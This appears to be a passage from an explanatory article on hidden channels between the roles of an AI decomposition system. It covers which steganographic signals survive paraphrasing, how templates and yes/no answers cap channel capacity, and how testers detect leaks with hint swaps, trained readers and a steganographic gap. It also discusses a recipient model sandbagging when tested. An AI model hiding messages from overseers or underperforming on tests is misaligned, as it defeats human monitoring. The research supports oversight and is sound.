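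A weak paraphraser also becomes more limited as the model whose text it rewrites gets stronger. Roger and Greenblatt point out that it may not be able to replace the writer's example with an equally good one. In a program, it may not know whether it can safely swap two steps, so it has to leave them in their original order. They suggest penalising text that is hard to paraphrase, such as an answer that uses an obscure example where a standard one exists.

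### What a faithful paraphrase preserves

The more basic problem is that a paraphraser is supposed to preserve meaning, and meaning can carry information too. Suppose a sub-answerer describes how an inspector examined a bridge. One accurate answer opens by saying he spent only 20 minutes there, and another opens with his long experience and leaves out the length of the visit. Even if a paraphraser changes every word of the second answer, the answer will still favour the inspector. The paraphraser can't add the length of the visit because it doesn't have the records.

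A leading sub-question can also stay leading after a faithful paraphrase. For example, "How early was Paramore formed?" might become "What is the earliest date for Paramore's formation?", which is no more neutral.

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* directly tests which hidden signals survive paraphrasing, using loan summaries like those in Farquhar and colleagues' experiment. The experimenters trained a Qwen model to convey nationality in six ways: two through formatting, two through wording or grammar, and two through the summary's claims about the applicant. The trained model then had to infer the correct decision from the summary.

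A second copy of the original model paraphrased the summaries, following one of two instructions. The mild instruction, adapted from one written for mathematical reasoning, was to keep all the details. The aggressive one was to disrupt every feature likely to hide information, including formatting, word choice and sentence structure, while keeping the content. The table shows the share of decisions the reader got right. Guessing would get about 50% right.

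| Where the summary carried the signal | Not paraphrased | Mild paraphrase | Aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting, first version | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Formatting, second version | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| Choice of words | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Grammar | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Meaning, first version | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Meaning, second version | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The mild paraphraser removed only the signal in the grammar. The aggressive one greatly weakened all four signals in formatting and wording but hardly affected the two in the meaning, even though more than two-thirds of the word pairs in its summaries were new. Some signal may have remained despite the 38%, because if acceptances and rejections were equally common, reversing the reader's answers would give the right one 62% of the time.

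The aggressive paraphraser also introduced mistakes. In one case it turned annual expenses into monthly expenses without changing the figure, which made them twelve times too high. In others it replaced exact sums with vague phrases. A model that compared 600 summaries with their paraphrases judged that the aggressive paraphraser had damaged the content of 16% of them, compared with 3% for the mild one.

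These mistakes also changed decisions. On summaries with nothing hidden in them, aggressive paraphrasing reduced the share of bad applications that a reader correctly rejected from 67% to 59%, apparently because vaguer wording obscured the warning signs. An overseer who checks the original sub-answers would miss such errors, so the overseer needs to check the paraphrases, which are what the recomposer reads.

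In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) found that a channel carried by the content of a model's reasoning survived ordinary paraphrasing, but paraphrasing that targeted the channel closed much of it.

That suggests aiming a paraphraser at a known channel instead of asking it to change as much as possible. In another experiment from the decision-theoretic study, a model reported coin flips in code words. The experimenters trained a small paraphraser to reduce the advantage of a reader who knew the code over one who didn't, without changing the informed reader's answer. The paraphraser nearly eliminated the advantage by making the hidden content clearer to the uninformed reader rather than removing it. This would help an overseer more than deletion, but the method needs a reader that already knows the code, and the code in this test was very simple.

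### Templates and human-written sub-questions

A designer can instead restrict the form of the sub-questions before anyone reads them. If the only permitted form is "When was [band] formed?", the decomposer can't ask how early or how recently the band formed. This is close to Lampson's remedy of letting the customer determine the bill. Fixing the form closes the wording route almost completely, as long as the decomposer can't put extra text in the blank. The system could enforce this by accepting only names that appear in the parent question or an earlier sub-answer.

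Templates don't control which sub-questions the decomposer picks. Suppose an organisation that reviews bridge inspections has approved 20 neutral sub-questions. If the decomposer may pick any five, there are 15,504 possible selections, so its selection can carry up to 13.9 bits to a recomposer that sees it. The order of the five could carry another 6.9 bits. If the decomposer must ask all 20 every time in a fixed order, the selection and order carry no information.

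But a fixed list wastes effort on questions that don't apply and may omit the one that matters, such as whether somebody had repaired the bridge the week before. If the decomposer is allowed to add its own question for unusual cases, that question reopens the channel, though the overseer would at least know which question to read most carefully.

A person could write the sub-questions for each case instead. This removes the model's choices, but a person who has read the user's hint may slant the questions too, so the writer should see the parent question without the hint. Writing sub-questions for every parent question would also take up much of the time that the system was meant to save, so this is more practical for important questions or for a type of question that comes up often.

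Even good sub-questions don't remove the loss of accuracy from isolation that Madhwal and colleagues found for GPT-5.1.

### Six yes/no answers

Restricting the sub-answers limits how much information they can pass to later steps. If six sub-answerers can each reply only "yes" or "no", there are 2⁶ = 64 possible sets of replies, which carry at most 6 bits in total. Those bits also have to carry the legitimate answers. If every question has a clear, checkable answer, a sub-answerer can't pass on anything else without giving a false answer, which the overseer could catch.

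A yes-or-no answer leaves no choice of phrasing, but it can still carry hidden information when either answer is defensible. If two of the six questions are judgment calls of this kind, the replies to them can carry up to 2 bits, which is more than enough for the user's hint.

Roger and Greenblatt's figures give an idea of how much more room free text has for hidden information. A small Llama 2 model's answers to everyday requests averaged 1,274 characters and 783 bits of entropy, here a measure of how uncertain the model's word choices were. Six such answers would total about 4,700 bits.

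| What each of the six sub-answers may be | Most that all six can carry |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | 6 bits |
| Yes, no or can't tell | 9.5 bits |
| Yes, no, partly or can't tell | 12 bits |
| A year from 1900 to 2026 | 41.9 bits |
| Free text of about 1,270 characters | About 4,700 bits for this model, with no fixed limit |

Most of the 4,700 bits would be ordinary content and harmless variation. But even if paraphrasing cut the hidden part to 2 bits per answer, six answers could still pass on 12 hidden bits, twice what six yes/no answers can carry in total. The limits in the table apply only if the recomposer receives nothing except the permitted answer. Passing on the answer's punctuation, or the time the model took to write it, would add capacity. The limits also don't cover the sub-questions, which the recomposer normally reads as well.

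Short answers lose qualifications. Suppose the sub-question is "Did the inspector examine the north cable?" and the true answer is "Yes, but only from the ground, because the access platform was closed." If the sub-answerer can reply only "yes" or "no", then "no" would be false, and "yes" may lead the recomposer to conclude that the inspection was thorough. Either way, the recomposer doesn't learn that the platform was closed.

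Forcing a yes or no here also makes the sub-answerer decide whether looking from the ground counts as an examination. The full answer didn't require that judgment, and a slanted sub-question could sway it. Allowing "partly" would avoid this, but it would increase the channel's capacity and still omit the reason. The decomposer could ask whether the inspector got within reach of the cable, but a bare "yes" to the first question gives it no reason to.

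The system can restrict a sub-answerer's answer without restricting its reasoning. Forbidding written steps would probably reduce accuracy, as it did for Radhakrishnan and colleagues' model. Instead, the sub-answerer could write a full page in its own context, and the system could pass only the final "yes" to later steps and keep the page for the overseer. The overseer would then read about the closed platform without the recomposer seeing it.

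Looser restrictions might help where yes-or-no answers are too limited. In Holtzman and West's tests, short jokes carried no detectable trace of the secret word, though this was partly because the model kept telling the same joke. Fairoze and colleagues suggest two possible defences against the readers they trained, making all replies the same length or altering them slightly, but they tested neither. Equal lengths would prevent reply length from carrying information, but the wording still could.

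### Using different models

Using different models as the decomposer and the sub-answerer should weaken a channel that depends on both interpreting a phrase the same way, because different models have fewer habits in common. However, Shirnin and Kudelya's mixed pairs still succeeded too often to rule out such a channel.

Other results suggest that some signals are specific to one model. Fairoze and colleagues found that a reader trained on one model's replies worked only partly on another's. In the decision-theoretic study, the experimenters trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher. Readers based on GPT-4.1 got more information from this text than readers based on the newer GPT-5, though none had learned the cipher. The experimenters suggest that models from the same family share some tendencies, but they think the newer models' stricter safety training might also explain the difference.

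Changing the reader doesn't help with a signal that would sway any reader, such as a favourable tone in a summary or the slant in the question "How early was Paramore formed?"

The choice of which role to change also matters. If the designer replaces only the sub-answerer, the decomposer and recomposer are still copies of one model, so the selection and order of the sub-questions could still carry a signal that the two share. Replacing only the recomposer leaves the same risk between the decomposer and the sub-answerer. Using three different models would avoid both risks, but the weakest model could then limit the whole system, and changing any of the three would mean testing the combination again.

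### Hiding the parent question from the recomposer

Removing the user's hint from the recomposer's context stops the recomposer from following it directly, though the sub-questions and their order can still reveal it.

Removing the whole parent question goes further, but it also removes the information the recomposer needs to combine the sub-answers. The years 1996 and 2004 alone don't show whether the user asked which band is older or how many years apart they formed. The recomposer therefore needs an instruction such as "Answer Yes if the first year is earlier." If the decomposer writes it, the instruction could also carry the hint.

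A short program could answer the band question by comparing the two years, and the phrasing of the sub-answers couldn't affect its result. Few hard questions can be answered by a rule that simple. For example, a recomposer that weighs six findings about a bridge inspection needs to know what the findings are for, or it can't notice that an important one is missing.

A designer who can identify the hint can delete it before the decomposer reads the question, but the decomposer still needs the parent question, which can contain a hint too. For example, "Was the inspection careless?" reveals that somebody suspects carelessness. The designer could instead ask "How did the inspector carry out the inspection?", but a good answer to that might not settle whether he was careless.

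## How can a decomposition system be tested for hidden channels?

A tester who can rerun the system can test whether a user's hint is getting through by swapping the hint and looking for changes, training a model to guess the hint from the sub-answers, or comparing how much two different readers gain from the same text. The hint may still get through even if the designer isolates every context, paraphrases the text and restricts the sub-questions, and reading one transcript won't settle whether it does.

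### Swapping the hint

In the band example, the tester runs the system once with a user who thinks the answer is Yes and once with a user who thinks it is No. Everything else stays the same, including the model version, the instructions and the contents of any shared folder or memory. Farquhar and colleagues did much the same when they swapped the applicants' nationality. The tester compares the sub-questions, the sub-answers and the final answer separately, because a recomposer that sees the hint may follow it.

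One run with each hint is not enough, because "When was Paramore formed?" might become "What year did Paramore form?" even with the same hint. Research on online advertising has the same problem. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) describes how Guha and colleagues tested whether Google's ads depended on a visitor's profile. Guha's group visited twice with one profile and once with another. The difference between the two identical visits showed how much the ads varied anyway, and the group attributed only larger differences to the profile. A profile that suggested a gay man drew many more ads for nursing schools, a connection that someone reading the ads would probably have missed.

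Tschantz and colleagues prove that a tester who can't see inside a system can't detect information flow with certainty. They also prove that an input interferes with an output, in Goguen and Meseguer's sense, exactly when changing it can cause the output to change while the other inputs stay fixed. A tester can therefore look for interference with an ordinary randomised experiment. Tschantz and colleagues recommend analysing the results with a permutation test.

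Suppose the system dates Paramore before 2004 in eight of ten runs with the No hint, but in only three of ten with the Yes hint. The permutation test pools the 20 dates, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of ten, and counts how often the number of pre-2004 dates in the two groups differs by five or more. That happens about 7% of the time, so the result is only suggestive. If the tester did 20 runs with each hint and found the same proportions (16 and 6), a difference that large would occur by chance only about 0.4% of the time.

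Longer sub-answers need a different comparison. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, collect the same number of answers to an original prompt and an altered one. They convert each answer to a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculate how similar each pair is. If the alteration matters, similarities between answers to the original prompt will differ from similarities between answers to the two prompts. They measure the difference, shuffle the answers between the prompts many times, and measure it again after each shuffle:

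p = (1 + c) / (1 + B)

Here B is the number of shuffles, and c is the number of shuffles that produced a difference at least as large as the real one. A small p means that chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

This method largely ignores wording because Rauba and colleagues care about changes in meaning. They want "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" to count as the same answer. This is a weakness when testing for hidden channels, since a model could signal through that choice of wording. Rauba and colleagues warn that a result of "no difference" doesn't mean the model writes the same text with the same probabilities. A tester should therefore also compare features such as length, word choice and which band comes first. With 20 unrelated features and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false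 alarm is 64%, so each feature needs a stricter threshold.

Small effects take many runs to detect. If a hint raised the share of early dates from 50% to 55%, an 80% chance of detecting the change would require about 1,565 runs with each hint. This assumes the standard test for comparing two proportions, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) recommends for unpaired samples. Running the band question that often would also provide no information about other questions. The sample-size formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) accounts separately for variation between questions and variation between repeated answers to one question, and repetition reduces only the second kind.

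A swap can also help locate the route. Tschantz and colleagues mention the "barium meal", in which investigators give each suspected leaker a different version of a secret and see which version reaches the newspapers. Similarly, a tester could tell the decomposer that the user thinks the answer is Yes and tell the recomposer that the user thinks it is No. If the final answer tends to match the decomposer's hint, that hint must have travelled through the sub-questions, the sub-answers or something the roles share.

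If the output changes after a swap, it depends on the hint, but this doesn't show that the decomposer meant to pass the hint on. The channel may not be hidden either, because the decomposer might have copied the hint into the sub-question.

### Training a reader

A swap test is most sensitive when the tester knows which features to compare. A trained reader can find patterns that nobody thought to list. The procedure in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) suits this purpose, and the readers that Fairoze and colleagues trained on guarded numbers worked on a similar principle. The tester:

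1. runs the system on many parent questions, choosing the user's hint each time by a coin toss
2. labels each set of sub-answers with the hint
3. shuffles the sets and divides them into a training part and a test part
4. trains a model on the training part to predict the hint
5. scores its guesses on the test part

If the sub-answers don't depend on the hint, the reader should be right about half the time. The reader should also see the parent question, because a late date for Paramore favours Yes in the band example but could favour No in another question. The coin toss ensures that the reader can't infer the hint from the parent question alone.

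A high score may come from information in plain sight. If a sub-answer mentions that the user expects a No, the reader will guess correctly, but so would an overseer. *Conditional probing* (2021) offers a way to allow for this when measuring what a model's internal states reveal. It compares a reader's performance with and without those states when the reader already has some baseline information. For sub-answers, the equivalent is

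score with stated content and full text − score with stated content alone

Suppose a reader is right 58% of the time when given only the dates, and 60% when given the full sub-answers. The phrasing then accounts for only two of the ten points above chance. The other eight still matter because the dates vary with the hint, but an overseer can catch false dates by looking them up.

### How many cases a faint trace needs

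A reader that is only guessing won't score exactly 50%. According to *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022), its accuracy on n test cases approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). To tell a reader that is right 55% of the time from one that is guessing, the tester therefore needs

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 785

test cases, plus those used for training. The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, counting scores both above and below 50%. The 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the reader, 0.25 is the variance of a single guess, and 0.05 is the reader's advantage over chance. With 785 cases, about 420 correct guesses would be enough to rule out luck at this level.

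The test cases have to be distinct. In explaining the size of a medical test set, *KinyaMed* (2026) notes that items generated from the same seed phrase are correlated, so the effective sample size is closer to the number of seeds than to the number of items. Likewise, ten runs of the band question count for less than one run each of ten different questions.

A reader that is right 55% of the time gets very little from each sub-answer. If its errors are equally common for both hints, its guess carries

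1 + 0.55 log₂ 0.55 + 0.45 log₂ 0.45 ≈ 0.007 bits

of the 1 bit in the hint. But small amounts add up. If 101 sub-answers each carry an independent trace of the same hint, a majority vote of 101 such guesses is right about 84% of the time.

| Accuracy on one sub-answer | Test cases needed | Bits per sub-answer | Accuracy of a majority vote over 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | about 4,900 | 0.001 | 66% |
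| 55% | 785 | 0.007 | 84% |
| 60% | 196 | 0.029 | 98% |

The band question has only two sub-answers, and a majority vote over five would be right just 59% of the time. But a system that splits sub-questions repeatedly could produce 101, as could an assistant that works for the same opinionated user all week. The traces probably wouldn't be independent, however. If the correlation between the reader's errors were 0.1, the 101 sub-answers would be equivalent to about nine independent ones, and the vote would be right about 62% of the time.

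A tester who stopped at 196 cases would miss a reader that is right 55% of the time in about 71% of tests. Even if a reader gets exactly half of 785 cases right, its true accuracy could still be 53%, and a majority vote over 101 independent guesses at that accuracy would be right 73% of the time. A tester worried about small leaks adding up across sub-answers should therefore also train a reader on all the sub-answers from one job together, since the recomposer sees them together.

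If a reader fails to find hidden information in a text, this shows only that the same reader, or a weaker one, could not have learned it. A stronger model might succeed with the same text, as might one that has more training examples or can choose the questions. Fairoze and colleagues, for example, trained an adversary that extracted full Social Security numbers from agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

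### Comparing a suspected recipient with an outsider

If a trained reader can recover the hint, the tester may want to know whether copies of the model share a private code or whether anyone could read the signal. Traditional detection methods don't answer this well. They compare a suspicious text with a reference sample of clean text, and Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that nobody has such a sample for a language model's reasoning. To collect one, a tester would already have to know which texts contain nothing hidden. Normal text also varies between models and with training, so a sample from one model may not work for another. Some codes also produce text with the same statistics as clean text, so comparing the texts would not detect them.

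Anwar and colleagues compare how much two readers benefit from the same text. One is the suspected recipient, which may be a copy of the model that wrote the text. The other, which they call the sentinel, is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. If the text contains a private message, the recipient should benefit more than the sentinel.

To measure the benefit, they build on *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), which defines information by what a reader with limited computing power can do with it. Anwar and colleagues let the tester choose the task and the way of scoring it, and define

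usable information = best score with the text − best score without it

steganographic gap = recipient's usable information − sentinel's usable information

Suppose the task is to name the user's hint. Without the sub-answers, both readers are right 50% of the time. With them, the recipient is right 70% of the time and the sentinel 55%. The recipient gains 20 points and the sentinel 5, so the gap is 15 points. Dividing by the recipient's gain gives a normalised gap of 0.75, so three-quarters of the recipient's gain came from information the sentinel couldn't use.

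To estimate these scores, Anwar and colleagues give both readers the same prompts, with and without the text, and average over many questions and several texts per question. They tell the readers to answer without reasoning first. If a text makes a reader do worse, the researchers count that reader's gain as zero, because the reader could have ignored the text.

Their experiments mostly used codes that they had supplied or trained models to use, so they could check whether the gap behaved sensibly. As they enciphered more of the words in the sentinel's copy of the text, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1. In a coin-flip task, a model that used four code words had a normalised gap of 0.92 over a sentinel that knew none of them, and 0.29 over one that knew two. But a model that used only two code words had a gap of 0.70 over a sentinel that knew neither. The sentinel lacked two words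 in both of the last two cases, so the number of words it doesn't know is a poor guide to how much it will miss. Giving the sentinel more time to reason also shrank the gap, because it worked out the code more often.

The steganographic gap is well suited to detecting short hints, which traditional methods easily miss. It reflects how much the message helps, so a single bit can produce a large gap if the task depends on that bit.

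### When the gap misleads

The gap can be zero even when the withheld fact has a large effect. In Anwar and colleagues' version of the loan task, the summary's tone carried the signal, and the untrained sentinel gained more from the summaries than the trained model did, so there was no positive gap. They conclude that the signal was public, which seems right, but a decision based on nationality is just as unfair when everyone can read the signal. A slanted sub-question might pass this test for the same reason. A swap test that changed the dates would still detect the slant.

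The measured gap also depends on the choice of sentinel. In the six-signal experiment that tested paraphrasing, the recipients outscored a second sentinel by 27 to 52 points. One signal, a positive or negative reading of an applicant's education and job, produced a gap of 28 points even though it resembles the tone that the first sentinel could detect. The second sentinel had trained on 1,500 summaries with no planted signal, which may have taught it to rely on the finances and ignore the tone.

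The largest gap was 52 points, partly because the summaries' unfamiliar style confused the sentinel, which accepted almost every application. Anwar and colleagues raised its accuracy from 48% to 65% by having it first rewrite each summary in its own style, which removed about a third of the gap. A positive gap may therefore mean only that the sentinel is worse at interpreting the text. They recommend trying several sentinels, because a gap that persists with strong ones is better evidence of a private code.

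A test can also miss a hidden message because the tester picked the wrong task. In one experiment, a cipher changed words but left numbers alone. The sentinel could still use the text to answer maths questions, so the gap was close to zero. The gap was large when the task was to notice remarks about being tested, because those remarks were in words. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tasks, some hidden message produces no gap on any of them. Adding tasks still helps, since it can only reduce the set of messages that go undetected.

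Leaving something out of the readers' context can hide a gap as well. For example, a text might reveal only whether two facts match, which is useless to a reader who knows neither, but a recomposer that knows one could work out the other. Both readers should therefore see whatever the real recomposer sees, such as the parent question and the order of the sub-answers. Even then, the test can miss a message that the recipient acts on much later, or a recipient that realises it is being tested and deliberately does badly. Anwar and colleagues think deliberately doing badly is harder than it sounds, because ignoring the text altogether would look suspicious. The recipient would instead have to match the sentinel's score without knowing which sentinel the tester had chosen.

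In another test, which Anwar and colleagues describe and criticise, Anthropic paraphrased reasoning written by a model after reinforcement learning, then trained two copies of the earlier model, one on the original reasoning and one on the paraphrases. If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, the original may have contained useful hidden content that paraphrasing removed, or the paraphraser may have damaged the ordinary content. If both copies do equally well, there may have been no hidden content, or it may have survived paraphrasing.

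Any of these tests can give a different result after more training. In Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment, signs of coordination between the two steps appeared only later in training, so an early comparison of readers would have found little sign of a private code. Developers should at least test the version that will run, with its final prompts and tools, and repeat the tests if any of these change.
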